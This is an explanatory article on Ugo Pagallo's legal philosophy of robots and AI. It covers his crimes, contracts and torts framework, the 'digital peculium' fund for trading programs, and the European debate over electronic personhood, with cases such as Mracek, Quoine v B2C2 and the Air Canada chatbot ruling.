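# Ugo Pagallo on robot law, AI liability and European AI governance

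## Who is Ugo Pagallo, and how does he frame the law of robots?

Ugo Pagallo (born 1961) is an Italian legal philosopher who writes about how the law should treat robots and artificial intelligence. He is a professor of jurisprudence, the theory of law and legal reasoning, at the University of Turin. His main work on the subject, a short book called *The Laws of Robots* (2013), examines whether existing law is adequate when a machine does something no person told it to do. It covers crimes, contracts and torts in turn.

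Pagallo earned his law degree at Bologna in 1983 and, according to his *Curriculum Vitae*, worked at Padua and at Pescara/Chieti before becoming a full professor at Turin in 2000. His chair there covers jurisprudence, legal theory and legal informatics, according to Nexa's *Ugo Pagallo*. He also practised as a lawyer and later joined the AI4People project and a European Commission expert group on liability, according to Georgetown Law. His early books, listed in Reading Length's *Ugo Pagallo*, had little to do with machines and include studies of the legal philosopher Giuseppe Capograssi (1990) and of Francis Bacon's legal thought (1995), and an introduction to "digital philosophy" from Leibniz to the mathematician Gregory Chaitin (2005). His recent work on AI includes *The Legal Challenges of AI Literacy Between Enforcement and Compliance* (Paseri, Durante and Pagallo, 2025), which compares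 how American executive orders and the EU's AI Act try to make people competent in dealing with AI.

Pagallo's 2013 book on robot law grew out of a thought experiment by Carson Reynolds and Masatoshi Ishikawa. In 2007 they imagined "robot thugs", machines that choose to commit a crime and carry it out, and considered how far such machines could be held accountable. In *Vital, Sophia, and Co* (2018), Pagallo recalls that three years after their work he extended the analysis from criminal law to contracts and to liability outside contract. His second paper, named in homage to their invented robot, Picciotto Roboto, examined how smart machines affect legal notions such as negligence and intent. *Three Roads to Complexity, AI and the Law of Robots* (2012) already divided the subject into crimes, contracts and torts, and the 2013 book summed up the work.

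### Crimes, contracts and torts

The division matters because one accident can fall under all three branches of law, and different people may be responsible under each. Suppose a hospital buys a robot to carry medicines along its corridors, and the robot knocks down a visitor.

In criminal law, the state seeks to punish the accused. A prosecutor would have to find a person who did something that was already a crime and, as a rule, prove a guilty state of mind, such as intent or recklessness, or at least serious carelessness. Contract law covers duties that people take on by agreement. The hospital might sue the manufacturer because the robot did not perform as promised. Tort law, which lawyers in continental Europe usually call extra-contractual liability, covers wrongs between people whether or not they have an agreement. The visitor can demand compensation for a broken hip despite having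 no contract about the robot with anyone.

The branches of law also differ in how they handle harms that the legislature did not foresee. Criminal courts in most legal systems may not extend an offence by analogy to cover such a harm, so a gap in the criminal code means an acquittal until parliament fills it. A civil judge must still decide the visitor's claim, and will borrow from the most similar rules, perhaps those on animals, employees or faulty goods.

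In tort, the visitor's chance of compensation depends heavily on whether liability requires fault. Under a fault-based rule, the visitor must show that somebody meant to do harm or failed to take reasonable care, for example because the hospital skipped maintenance or the programmer ignored a known bug. Under strict liability, the visitor does not have to prove this. The keeper of a dangerous animal pays for a bite however good the fence was, and in Europe the maker of a defective product pays for the injury it causes even if the factory took every precaution. The usual justification is that whoever profits from a risky activity should bear its costs, and can insure against them more easily than the victim can. The choice between the two rules is pressing for machines that learn, because a robot may do something nobody involved could have foreseen, even though they all took reasonable care.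 The visitor would then have to pay the hospital bill under a fault-based rule, while strict liability would make the owner or maker responsible for a risk they could not fully control.

### "Who pays?"

In *The Laws of Robots*, Pagallo starts from a lawyer's question, "Who pays?", and sets aside the dispute over how to define a robot. Much writing on robots begins with a definition, and the definitions have changed over time. The first industrial robot, the UNIMATE, was installed in a General Motors plant in New Jersey in 1961 to weld and handle die-castings, and for decades "robot" meant a reprogrammable machine of that kind. Later authors described robots as machines that sense, think and act. Sebastian Thrun, who directed Stanford's AI laboratory, emphasized the ability to perceive something complex and decide appropriately.

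This is sensible, because a definition would settle very little. Whether the visitor gets compensation depends on who was behind the machine and what rule governs them, not on whether an engineer would classify it as a robot, a vehicle or a medical device. The machine's behaviour does matter, and Pagallo picks out three traits of systems that learn: they change their own decision rules, improve through contact with people and other machines, and respond to their surroundings by altering their internal states. Together these traits explain why the person who switched the machine on may be unable to predict what it will do next.

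Pagallo answers the question by crossing two lists. The first contains the positions that a robot could hold in the legal system:

- It could be a legal person, with rights and duties of its own, as a human being or a company is.
- It could be an accountable agent, whose acts create rights and obligations in civil law although it is not a person. His historical model is the Roman slave, who had no legal personality and could still do business with legal effect.
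- It could be merely a source of responsibility for somebody else, as a dog is for its owner. Most legal systems have so far put robots here, because they treat them as tools.

The second list contains the conditions that determine whether someone is legally responsible for harm. Under immunity, no one is responsible even though harm has occurred, as when a diplomat is protected from prosecution. Strict liability is the rule just described. "Unjust damages" is Pagallo's term for ordinary fault-based liability. It resembles the wording of article 2043 of the Italian Civil Code, which requires anyone who intentionally or carelessly causes another person "unjust damage" to pay compensation.

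Three positions and three conditions give nine combinations. Each entry below explains what one combination would mean, and Pagallo's own examples (robot soldiers, robo-traders and service robots) appear where they fit best.

| Position of the robot | Immunity | Strict liability | Unjust damages |
|---|---|---|---|
| Legal person | The robot owes nothing | The robot pays, careful or not | The robot pays if it was at fault |
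| Accountable agent | The robot's dealings give nobody a claim against it | A robo-trader makes a ruinous deal, and the loss falls on its own account without proof of fault | The robot's account pays only if its conduct fell below a set standard |
| Source of responsibility | A robot soldier kills a civilian, and no human being is punishable | A service robot injures a passer-by, and its owner pays regardless of care | A service robot injures a passer-by, and its owner pays only if careless |

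The first example is the soldier. A conviction for an unlawful killing normally requires a human with a guilty mind. If an autonomous weapon picks a target that neither the commander nor the designer chose or expected, the prosecutor may find nobody who meets that requirement, and the result is immunity even if no legislator intended it. International lawyers were already debating a ban on such weapons when Pagallo wrote in 2012.

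The robo-trader, a program that buys and sells on its user's behalf, falls under contract law. On the traditional view, its deals are its user's deals, which puts it in the bottom row with every other tool. Moving it up a row means that the law gives legal effect to the program's own conduct, which raises the question of how the program could pay what it owes. Pagallo suggests a fund attached to the program, a "digital peculium" modelled on the property that a Roman master let a slave manage.

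With the service robot, only the column changes. The owner is the defendant in either case, but the column sets what the victim has to prove, which determines who bears the loss from an accident that no reasonable person could have prevented.

The top row has no real cases, and Pagallo wants it to stay that way for the foreseeable future, for reasons that belong to the dispute over legal personhood. The grid is immediately useful for separating that dispute from the others. One can favour strict liability for the owners of robots without taking a view on whether robots should have rights, and one can make a trading program accountable without making it a legal person.

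The grid fits some parts of the law better than others. Its columns come from the law of compensation, which is concerned with who pays. Criminal law is concerned with punishment and generally disfavors strict liability, so the middle column rarely applies there. Contract fits awkwardly for a different reason, because in many systems a party who breaks a promise owes damages even if they were not careless. The framework works best for torts and, not coincidentally, the later European debate about AI liability took place mostly in the two right-hand columns of the bottom row.

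### Plain cases and hard cases

To decide which boxes cause problems, Pagallo uses a distinction from H. L. A. Hart, the twentieth-century Oxford legal philosopher. Hart imagined a rule that bans vehicles from a park. Everybody who knows the language knows that the rule covers a family car, but it is unclear whether it covers a toy car with an electric motor. Hart argued that general words have a core of settled meaning and a fringe of doubt, and that in the fringe the judge has to choose by balancing the interests at stake, much as a legislator would.

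Ronald Dworkin, a major critic of Hart, denied that the law has such gaps. His favourite example was an 1889 New York case in which a young man poisoned his grandfather and then claimed his inheritance under the will. The statute on wills contained no exception for murderers, but the court rejected his claim on the principle that no one may profit from his own wrong. Dworkin argued that this principle was already part of the law, and that a judge who reasons well enough can find the right answer even when the rules do not settle the case.

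For Pagallo, a hard case is one on which competent lawyers disagree about the meaning of the terms, the way those terms connect in a legal argument, or the principles that should prevail. Robots raise all three kinds of disagreement. One disputed term is "defect" in the European law on defective products, which goes back to a 1985 directive. In 2018 Pagallo thought it far from clear whether a system acquires a defect when it changes through learning or updates. When two trading programs make a deal that neither user knew about, lawyers may agree on what "consent" means but disagree about how to get from the users' consent to the contract. A court has to weigh principles when it chooses between compensating an injured visitor and sparing a careful manufacturer.

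Pagallo expects robots to produce "a new generation of 'hard cases'" in all three fields. Whether these cases require new law depends partly on whether Hart or Dworkin was right about hard cases. If Hart was right, existing law gives no answer in such cases and somebody has to make one. On Dworkin's view, existing law may fully cover a case even when the answer is difficult to find. Pagallo therefore needs more than the difficulty of these cases to show that robots need new law.

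### Choosing the level of abstraction

Part of that argument is the method of levels of abstraction, which Pagallo takes from Luciano Floridi, an Italian philosopher of information. A level of abstraction is a choice of which features of a thing to observe and which to ignore. A wine taster, for example, attends to colour, aroma and acidity, while a buyer attends to producer, vintage and price. Both describe the same bottle correctly, but they can't settle whether the wine is "good" until they notice that they are observing different things. In Pagallo's terms, the level is an interface that fixes the observables and variables of the analysis, and the result is a model of the field.

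His own observables are the two lists behind the grid, which include neither consciousness nor the capacity to suffer. He holds that a machine's accountability in business is a matter of efficient transactions, and that one can examine it without knowing whether the machine has subjective experience. He complains that many writers treat legal accountability and legal personhood as one issue when they are different.

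The method clears up real confusions, but the choice of level partly determines the conclusion. An analysis that leaves out intentions from the start will not persuade someone who believes that only a being with its own intentions can make a promise. Pagallo's best reply, drawn from Roman law, is that commercial law has long attached consequences to acts without first settling the actor's status, and can do so again if the arrangement works. That reply is good where money is concerned, but much weaker in criminal law, where the defendant's state of mind is usually the central issue.

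### Law as meta-technology

The last chapter of the book turns from single cases to the purpose of legal rules. Pagallo describes law as a meta-technology, a technique for governing other techniques. The Austrian jurist Hans Kelsen had earlier regarded law as a social technique with a simple form: if someone does A, then officials should impose B. On this view, liability rules are instruments, and one can judge them by how they affect the people who design, sell and use robots. If strict liability falls on owners, they will buy insurance or buy fewer robots. If the rule requires proof of fault, robots cost less to run, but injured people bear more of the cost of their injuries. Lawmakers can also act earlier, by setting safety standards or by permitting trials in a limited area before they fix a general rule.

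This way of thinking makes the subject practical, but it also raises the worry that technology changes faster than the law that governs it. Pagallo still has this worry. More than a decade after the book, Paseri and colleagues list the pace of technological innovation as one of four kinds of legal problem that AI literacy raises. The others are the development of new standards, the forms of accountability and the effectiveness of soft law (guidance without binding force).

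### The "no new issues" thesis

Pagallo uses this framework to test the claim, which many lawyers find natural, that robots raise no new legal issues. Courts have dealt with runaway horses, exploding boilers and disloyal employees, each time extending the existing categories of crime, contract and tort to cover them. The American judge Frank Easterbrook made a similar point about the internet in 1996, when he compared "cyberlaw" to a "law of the horse", a collection of cases that share a subject but no legal principle. On this view, a robot is a tool, whatever it does counts as the act of the person or company using it, and the existing rules apply to that act.

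Pagallo thinks this is right about many cases but wrong about some important ones. In the 2012 paper, he argues that legal systems will for the first time hold people responsible for what "an artificial state-transition system 'decides' to do", meaning the output of a machine that moves between internal states by rules it may itself revise. This argument is too quick, because horses and employees also make decisions, and the law already holds owners and employers responsible for them. The law has not previously dealt with a decision-maker that its manufacturer can alter by remote update after the sale, and that has neither an animal's familiar habits nor an employee's capacity to be sued. Whether the old legal categories can still handle that combination has to be worked out field by field, because the answer may differ for a robot soldier, a trading program and a hospital robot.

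## Who should pay when a robot causes harm?

Pagallo's answer depends on the branch of law. In criminal law, he leaves responsibility with human beings. In contract law, he would make some machines liable for their own contracts, with claims paid from a fund. This proposal is the most original part of the book and also the easiest to attack. In tort law, the owner's liability would depend on what the robot does and how it came to behave that way.

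### Crimes

Pagallo rejects convicting robots. A conviction expresses blame, which presupposes a defendant who understood what it was doing and could have chosen otherwise. Gabriel Hallevy, an Israeli criminal lawyer, disagreed in 2010, arguing that a program that registers facts and pursues a goal could meet the law's tests for knowledge and intent. In *Contracts*, the fourth chapter of the book, Pagallo (2013) argues that robots have too little autonomy to be criminally accountable but arguably enough to be a new kind of agent in contract law.

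A prosecutor therefore has to find the responsible human, which is usually easy. If a gang programs a security robot to open a bank vault, the gang has committed the robbery and the robot was its instrument. If the robot does more than the gang planned, accomplice liability applies. In some American states, a person who helps with one crime is also liable for a further crime that was its natural and probable consequence. If the robot crushes a guard who blocks the door, the prosecutor has to show that violence was a foreseeable result of sending it to rob a bank. The robot's state of mind doesn't matter, and both examples are plain cases in Hart's sense.

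Liability is harder to assign in military use, because when an autonomous weapon hits the wrong target, the state may be immune and the soldiers may have followed every rule. But Pagallo notes that under American federal law a government agency's immunity does not extend to its contractors, so the weapon's maker may still face a civil claim. Nobody in this debate proposes to hold the weapon itself responsible. As Pagallo (2018) points out in *Apples, oranges, robots*, the United Nations meetings on such weapons have been about the responsibility of military and political authorities.

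Causation is the other source of hard cases. Curtis Karnow, an American lawyer, predicted in 1996 that legal causation would break down once many programs from many makers acted together, because no single person could have foreseen the result. Pagallo doesn't go that far, but he expects robots' growing autonomy to make it harder to apply the ideas of foreseeable harm and individual fault. In a criminal court, that difficulty leads to acquittal, and the victim has to seek compensation under civil law.

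### Contracts: the robot as a tool

Trading programs already send bids, accept offers, negotiate terms and execute contracts, and they need very little intelligence to do so. Economists have run laboratory auctions with "zero intelligence" agents, which pick bids and offers at random, subject only to a ban on deliberately losing money. These agents outperformed untrained human traders, and markets made up entirely of them still tended towards the competitive price. The agents also produced bubbles and crashes when too much happened at once. Pagallo explains the good results with an idea from the economist Friedrich Hayek, that the intelligence lies in the rules of the market and not in the individual trader. This suits his argument because it means the law could give effect to a program's offers without crediting it with a mind. However, good results across the market do not protect the owner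 of a program that buys at the top of a bubble.

The usual legal treatment of such programs is the robots-as-tools approach. Pagallo sets it out in four steps, with a robot R, a principal P on whose behalf it acts, and a counterparty C:

1. R negotiates and makes a contract with C on behalf of P.
2. R's acts count as P's acts, so the resulting rights and obligations bind P directly.
3. P cannot escape by claiming that she never intended this contract or that R made a decisive mistake.
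4. If R behaved erratically, P may claim damages from its designer or producer. She has to prove that R was defective, that the defect existed while the manufacturer still controlled R, and that the defect was the proximate cause of her loss, meaning a cause close enough for the law to count.

In 1999, American drafters proposed a uniform statute on computer transactions under which an electronic agent's operations bind the person who chose to use it, even if no human being knew about those operations. A United Nations working group justified such rules by saying that a tool "has no independent volition of its own".

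Pagallo first objects that this misdescribes what happens, because P did not want the particular contract that R made and often could not have described it beforehand. She handed over the decision itself, which the Italian legal theorist Giovanni Sartor calls "cognitive delegation", and her obligations arise because she gave R authority to decide. Pagallo also denies that P must bear every consequence of R's conduct just because she delegated. If C must have noticed that R had made a basic mistake about the price or the goods, P should be able to have the contract annulled, as she could if a human agent had made the same mistake. Finally, he objects that the approach makes the principal bear the whole loss, which ought to be divided among the company that operates the robot, the customer who uses it and the people who deal with it. He likens the result to a "Hegelian night" in which different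 kinds of responsibility cannot be told apart.

The point about delegation is true but doesn't change who owes the money, since P owes it on either account. The point about mistakes does change who owes it, but dropping the third step could answer that objection. Many legal systems already release a person who mistypes a price if the buyer knew about the mistake, and they can do the same for a person whose software gets a price wrong. So the objection shows that the tool rule is too strict, but not that the robot must be an agent. The complaint about dividing the loss is the most serious of the three, and Pagallo relies on other people's work for it.

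### Which mistake, and whose loss?

Samir Chopra and Laurence White, in *A Legal Theory for Autonomous Artificial Agents* (2011), distinguish three ways in which a program that makes contracts can go wrong. In a specification error, somebody gives the program the wrong instructions. In an induction error, a program with some discretion wrongly infers from the contracts its principal has accepted that she would accept another. A malfunction is a fault in the software or hardware. Pagallo condenses their analysis into a table showing who should bear the loss.

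| Who bears the loss? | Specification error | Induction error | Malfunction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator | Pays | Pays | Does not always pay |
| User | Pays | Does not pay | Does not always pay |
| Third party | Does not pay | Does not pay | Pays in some cases |

The rows describe different kinds of transaction. The operator's row applies when the operator is also the principal, like a shop that runs its own website. The user's row applies when a customer is the principal and somebody else operates the program. The answers follow a principle from the economics of law that the loss should fall on the "least-cost avoider", the party who could have prevented it most cheaply.

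A shop's agent might list a €400 coffee machine at €4 because the manager typed a 99% discount instead of 9%. This is a specification error. Under the table's rule, the shop bears the loss because it could have checked the figure, while the buyer may think the machine is a loss leader, an item sold below cost to attract customers. If the agent set the price itself, having learned from past clearance sales that the manager tolerates deep cuts on slow-moving stock, this is an induction error, and the shop pays again. If the software has crashed and the page shows €4 beside every product, along with a line of garbled text, the buyer can see that something is wrong. The buyer is then the cheapest avoider and should lose the bargain. On the tool approach, the shop would have to honour the price in all three cases and would give up €396 on each machine.

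The example also shows a weakness in the table. A reasonable buyer might well be suspicious of a 99% discount on a coffee machine, whatever caused it. If the same typing error had produced a price of €340, nobody would have noticed. The buyer's claim depends on how visible the mistake was, and the type of error is only a rough guide to that. Chopra and White make this point when they describe specification and induction errors as "less obvious" to outsiders than to the operator.

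The table is more useful when the operator and the principal are different people. Suppose a collector uses an auction site's bidding agent to look for a camera. If she enters a ceiling of €5,000 when she meant €500, she made the mistake and bears the loss. If the agent infers from her earlier purchases that she would like a second camera and buys one, the loss should fall on the site, which designed the agent and can correct the way it generalises. If a fault makes the agent raise its own winning bid forty times in a minute while the seller watches, the seller shouldn't be able to keep the inflated price. The tool approach makes the collector primarily liable for all three. The table's column for induction errors was written for more capable agents than eBay's bidding system, which Chopra and White use as their example. A program that only raises bids up to a fixed ceiling has no discretion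 and can hardly make an induction error.

The table doesn't specify how the site would bear the loss. The seller's contract for that purchase might be with the site, or the collector might pay the seller and then recover the money from the site. If the site became insolvent, the seller would go unpaid in the first case and the collector in the second.

Whether a program can be a legal agent also depends on national law. Pagallo notes that in France and Italy an agent must have legal personality, so a program cannot be one unless the law changes. Anglo-American law in principle allows an agent that lacks the capacity to contract for itself. Most civil law systems also require an agent to be of sound mind, and if they applied that requirement to machines, third parties would bear the risk of every malfunction.

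### The digital peculium

The digital peculium would give a program a fund to pay what it owes. It is modeled on the Roman *peculium*, a fund that a slave managed but the master still owned, and that worked almost like the capital of a limited company. A merchant who traded with the slave could normally claim only up to the value of the fund, so the master's other wealth was safe. Pagallo wants the digital version to protect owners from being ruined by their robots while still letting the people who deal with robots get paid.

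Pagallo describes two ways to limit liability to a robot's own fund. In the milder one, the owner remains liable, but only up to the value of the fund. In the stronger one, the law removes the owner, operator and maker from the dispute, and only the robot's fund pays. His example is "i-Jeeves", a robotic assistant that plans a professor's lecture tour of Europe and books the flights and hotels. The hotels could enforce the bookings against the assistant's fund, and the professor would know the maximum cost of a bad itinerary.

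Suppose a coffee importer gives a purchasing program a fund of €50,000. The program misreads a harvest report and orders far more beans than the importer can sell. The importer refuses delivery, and the grower resells the beans at a loss of €80,000. Under the tool approach, the importer owes the full €80,000. Under a digital peculium, the fund pays €50,000 and the grower loses the other €30,000 despite having done nothing wrong. The fund protects the importer by shifting part of the loss to the grower. Owners also have a reason to keep the fund small, because creditors cannot reach money outside it.

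Pagallo proposes adding compulsory insurance and a public register. The insurance could cover the missing €30,000 in return for a premium from the importer. The register could show the size of the fund and the kinds of business the program may do, much as a Roman master could post a legible notice in front of the shop. The grower could then refuse an order too large for the fund, or ask the importer for a guarantee. Earlier writers had suggested parts of this scheme. Karnow and others proposed registering programs the way companies are registered, Anthony Bellia suggested giving them capital, and Sartor wanted their financial position to be transparent.

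The register would have to set money aside for each open contract, not just display a balance. Otherwise, two growers might check it on the same morning, see €50,000, and each accept an order that ends in a loss of €40,000, leaving them €30,000 short between them. Roman law dealt with such shortfalls through the *actio tributaria*, which made a master who knew about his slave's trading divide the business assets among the creditors in proportion to their claims. Here, each grower would receive €25,000.

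Insurance depends on estimating the risk. Pagallo uses the economist Frank Knight's distinction between measurable risk and unmeasurable uncertainty. Scarce data can make premiums high, and he reports that those for scientific drone flights had come to nearly 85% of the operating cost per flight hour. He expected driverless car programmes to supply enough data to set both the premiums and the size of the fund. That is plausible for cars, which log millions of similar journeys, but less so for a trading program whose maker replaces the underlying model twice a year.

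The Roman precedent is also less helpful than Pagallo suggests. The cap on a master's liability applied when a slave traded with the *peculium* on his own account. A master who appointed a slave to manage a shop owed the debts of that business in full, unless he had warned customers not to deal with the slave. The notices that Pagallo quotes at length belong to this rule of full liability. A purchasing program that a company deploys in its own business looks much more like the shop manager, so under Roman law the importer might well have owed the whole €80,000.

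In his 2018 article, Pagallo still aimed to protect both sides but said that his conclusions did not amount to adopting "any Roman solution". Others have taken up the idea for a different reason. Izumo (2018), in *Digital Specific Property of Robots*, considers electronic personality premature for machines at their current level and turns to Pagallo's peculium as a possible alternative. The fund appeals to lawyers who want machines to have assets but not rights mainly because it offers an alternative to personality.

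### Torts

Pagallo accepts that the peculium does not cover most harm to strangers. A visitor whom a hospital robot knocks down in a corridor never agreed to take any risk and had no chance to look the robot up first, as a grower can with a purchasing program. Pagallo thinks a fund with compulsory insurance could work for some accidents, such as those that driverless cars cause. For the rest, he turns to older rules that make one person liable for another's behaviour.

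A robot that causes harm could be compared to a child, an animal or an employee, and the law treats each differently. Under the Italian Civil Code, parents pay for harm done by their young child unless they prove that they could not have prevented it. An animal's owner pays unless they prove that a chance event caused the damage. Employers pay for harm their staff do in the course of the job, even if they prove that they chose and supervised them carefully. A household robot that picks up its habits from the family is something like a child, while a robot that delivers medicines for a hospital is doing an employee's job. Pagallo observes that robots of the same model will come to behave quite differently depending on how people train, treat and manage them. An owner's conduct can therefore matter in a way that it does not with an ordinary appliance.

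The comparison settles who has to prove what, and that often settles the case. Pagallo's illustration is Roland Mracek, who had prostate surgery at the Bryn Mawr Hospital in Philadelphia in June 2005 with a da Vinci surgical robot. The robot flashed error messages, shut down and would not restart. Mracek, who afterwards suffered erectile dysfunction and groin pain, sued the hospital and the manufacturer, Intuitive Surgical. The court dismissed the hospital from the suit. Against the manufacturer, Mracek had several ways to win:

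- Under strict product liability, he had to prove that the robot was defective, that the defect existed while the manufacturer controlled it, and that it caused his injuries. The same requirements applied to his claim for breach of warranty.
- Under a malfunction theory, he did not need to identify the defect, but he had to show that a malfunction occurred and rule out abnormal use and other reasonable causes.
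- Under negligence, he had to prove that the manufacturer fell below the required standard of care and that this injured him.

Mracek offered no expert report, because he thought any juror could see that a machine that shuts down in the operating theatre is defective. The trial court ruled against him without a trial in 2009. The appeal court agreed in 2010, finding no evidence from which a jury could infer that the malfunction had caused his injuries. Pagallo treats this as a plain case, because the familiar concepts of defect, cause and care were enough to decide it. That is correct as legal analysis. But Mracek lost even though his main claim did not require him to prove fault, which shows how little strict liability may help a patient who has to explain the inner workings of a complex machine.

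Pagallo worries that strict liability will make people think twice before using robots that do useful work. Richard Posner, the American judge and pioneer of the economic analysis of law, saw this effect as an advantage, since the best way to control accidents from a new and dangerous activity may be to have less of it. *Liability for Robots I* goes further than Pagallo, saying that in the extreme case the choice of liability rule could stop technological progress.

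On Pagallo's reasoning, negligence should replace strict liability where the owner's handling shapes the robot's behaviour and where the robot does enough good that deterring its use would be a real loss. The family with the household robot, like parents, could then avoid paying by proving that they had trained and supervised it properly. Strict liability would remain for machines that resemble dangerous animals. But the deterrence argument needs more support than he gives it. Under strict liability, someone whose gain from a robot exceeds the harm it is expected to do will still use it, and pay for the harm out of the gain. The rule discourages worthwhile use only if nobody can price the risk, or if much of the benefit goes to people who do not share the cost. Both may be true of a new technology, but showing this requires evidence about the particular robot.

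### Today's AI agents

AI agents now shop, book and negotiate on instructions in ordinary language, which is closer to i-Jeeves than to the bidding programs of 2013. The law has mostly kept to the tool approach, with a correction for obvious mistakes. In 2024 UNCITRAL, the United Nations body for international trade law, adopted a Model Law on Automated Contracting. It attributes an automated system's action to the person who uses the system for that purpose, unless the parties have agreed on another procedure. But the other party may not rely on an action if the user could not reasonably have expected it and the other party knew, or should have known, that the user did not expect it. The model law binds nobody until a state enacts it, but it meets Pagallo's objection about mistakes without making the program an agent or giving it a fund. The buyer of the €4 coffee machine would probably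 lose under this rule if the agent had set the price by itself.

The rule is harder to apply when there are programs on both sides. In 2017 a fault on the Singapore cryptocurrency exchange Quoine led software run by a trading firm, B2C2, to sell ether at about 250 times the market rate. The software was using a fallback price that its programmer had set for when market data ran out. Quoine reversed the trades and B2C2 sued. In 2020 Singapore's Court of Appeal ruled for B2C2 by a majority. On the question of mistake, the majority looked at what the programmer knew when writing the software. It found that the programmer was not aware that anyone would trade at such a price by mistake. The dissenting judge thought that any reasonable trader who saw the trades would have recognised a fundamental error at once. On Chopra and White's approach the dissent has much in its favour, since the price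 was absurd, but it requires a court to imagine a human watching the trades, although the market was designed to run without human observers.

Language also makes it harder to tell specification from induction. Suppose a traveller asks an agent for a cheap flight to Paris next weekend, and it buys a non-refundable ticket that leaves at five in the morning. Perhaps she specified too little, in which case she bears the loss according to the table, or perhaps the agent inferred too much, in which case the operator does. The UNCITRAL rule does not help, because the airline has no reason to suspect a mistake. The dispute is between the traveller and the company that supplies the agent, which will usually have written their contract. Pagallo had already noticed that software developers often use contracts to limit or exclude their liability.

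The tool approach works well when a business uses an agent to deal with consumers. In 2024 a tribunal in British Columbia ordered Air Canada to compensate a passenger after the airline's chatbot misinformed him about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's suggestion that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions. A capped fund like the peculium would have given the passenger nothing he needed and might have given the airline a better defence. The peculium makes more sense between two businesses whose programs trade with each other at high speed, because each program could check the other's available funds before every deal.

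## Should AI systems have a legal status of their own?

A trading program that pays its debts from its own fund is already something like a small company. In *Civil Law Rules on Robotics* (2017), the European Parliament went a step further and raised the possibility of treating some robots as persons. Its resolution did not bind anyone. Parliament asked the European Commission to study several ways of paying for the harm that robots cause:

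- compulsory insurance for certain kinds of robot
- a compensation fund alongside the insurance
- limited liability for makers, owners and users who pay into the fund
- a choice between one fund for all robots and a separate fund for each category
- a public register that links each robot to its fund and shows the limits of its liability
- in the long run, a status for the most sophisticated robots as "electronic persons responsible for making good any damage they may cause"

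Nearly all the later argument was about the last item, although Parliament had heavily qualified it. Parliament stated that for the time being responsibility must lie with a human, and in its detailed recommendations on liability it asked for insurance and a fund without mentioning electronic persons. The other items closely resemble the scheme of funds, insurance and registers that Pagallo had proposed in 2013, and none of them requires a robot to be a person.

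In spring 2018 Nathalie Nevejans, a law lecturer at the University of Artois, drafted an open letter urging the Commission to drop the idea of electronic personality. Euronews (2018) reported more than 150 signatories in April, and there were 257 by 8 June, according to a signatory's account in RENFORCE Blog's *Legal Status of Robots* (2018). The signatories called the idea "ideological and nonsensical and non-pragmatic". They said Parliament had "a superficial understanding" of how robots learn and how unpredictable they are, according to The Irish Times' *Robotics experts tell EU to stop relying on science fiction*. The signatory on the blog also doubted Parliament's definition of autonomy as the ability to make and carry out decisions free of outside control. One could argue that even the Game of Life, a simple simulation on a grid, makes decisions under that definition.

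On legal grounds, the signatories argued that no existing model of personality fits a robot. If robots had the status of human beings, they would acquire human rights, which would conflict with the European Convention on Human Rights. UP' Magazine's *Is there any legal liability for robots?* quotes the letter's point that the status of a company presupposes human beings who represent and direct it. The signatories also rejected the model of the Anglo-American trust, in which a trustee manages property for somebody else's benefit.

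The human rights argument is weak, because a legislature can grant legal powers one at a time. Chesterman (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Limits of Legal Personality*, suggests that the signatories may have wrongly assumed that a status modelled on natural persons must include every human right. The argument about companies is better, because someone has to decide whether a robot will fight a lawsuit or settle it, and if that person is human, the victim might as well sue them directly.

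### Apples and oranges

Pagallo answered both sides in two 2018 papers, agreeing with the letter about legal personhood but not about legal agency. In both papers, he recommended setting aside full legal personhood for AI systems in the medium term, taking seriously new forms of accountability for them in civil law, and testing those forms before applying them generally.

In *Apples, oranges, robots*, Pagallo criticizes the European Parliament for never making clear whether an electronic person would be a full legal person, an accountable agent in business, or both. He identifies four arguments that confuse accountability (the apples) with personhood (the oranges).

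Some scholars hold that a program cannot be an agent in law unless it is first a legal person. Pagallo disagrees, citing Roman slaves, who did business without being legal persons, and the European Union, which he says existed for almost two decades without legal personality. The Union was created in 1993 and gained express legal personality only in 2009, but it signed international agreements in between. Many lawyers, however, concluded from those agreements that it must already have been a legal person, and the older European Community, which handled trade, had legal personality all along. Roman slaves are the better example, although Pizzetti (2025), in *Robots and the Transformations of Legal Personhood*, notes that Roman law hardly developed a general concept of legal personhood. A legal system can evidently separate agency from personhood, but some current systems, such as French and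 Italian law, do not.

Other writers argue on moral grounds that once robots act as agents, we ought to treat them as persons. Chopra and White suggest that legal personhood would avoid debates with uncomfortable echoes of slavery. J. Storrs Hall, in *Beyond AI* (2007), considers a robot conscious to the extent that it sums up its actions in a single narrative, and free to the extent that it uses that narrative to weigh what to do next. Pagallo calls this camp "The Front of Robotic Liberation". He replies that the law recognises human beings as persons because of their dignity, consciousness and capacity to suffer, none of which matters to a program's role in business.

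A more practical argument compares robots with companies, which are legal persons for reasons of efficiency. Shawn Bayern, an American law professor, has argued that existing American law would let someone create a company, add an AI system as a member and then resign, leaving no human members. Chesterman calls this a "somewhat tortured" reading. Pagallo replies that incorporation is only one tool among several, and that in Europe it would be a "Pyrrhic victory", because most European companies lack rights to privacy and political speech and cannot commit crimes. That overstates the difference, because France has prosecuted companies since 1994 and the European Court of Human Rights has protected both companies' free expression and the privacy of their premises.

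His main point still holds, since a lawmaker who wants robots to pay their debts can borrow that one feature of companies and leave the rest. But this also blurs his own distinction, because many lawyers use "legal person" for anything with rights or duties of its own, however few. On that usage, a program whose debts can be paid only from its own fund is a legal person with very few powers, and the two categories Pagallo separates differ only in degree.

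The remaining argument starts from the absence of accountability. If nobody can hold robots to account, the reasoning goes, they should not be persons.

### The "two abuses"

The computer scientist Joanna Bryson and the lawyers Mihailis Diamantis and Thomas Grant made the best-known case of this kind in 2017. They accept that a legislature can make almost anything a legal person, with as many or as few rights as it likes, but they judge doing so by whether it would help the human beings the law exists to serve. They warn that people would use robots to shield themselves from liability, and that robots would violate people's rights and no one could hold the robots accountable.

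Their warning example is the International Tin Council, through which a group of states tried to control the price of tin. The price collapsed in 1985 and the Council could not pay its debts. In 1989 the House of Lords ruled that the creditors had contracted with the Council alone and could not recover their money from its member states. Courts sometimes hold a company's owners responsible, but rarely and unpredictably, and an advanced robot might have nobody still giving it instructions. The robot could also run out of money, and a court cannot send it to prison.

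Company law shows how the liability shield would work. In *Walkovszky v. Carlton* (1966), a pedestrian injured by a New York taxi sued Carlton, who had divided his fleet among ten companies, each with two cabs and the minimum insurance of $10,000. The state's highest court held that dividing the business this way did not alone make him personally liable. If a robot could owe damages itself, its operator would not need to set up separate companies to get this protection.

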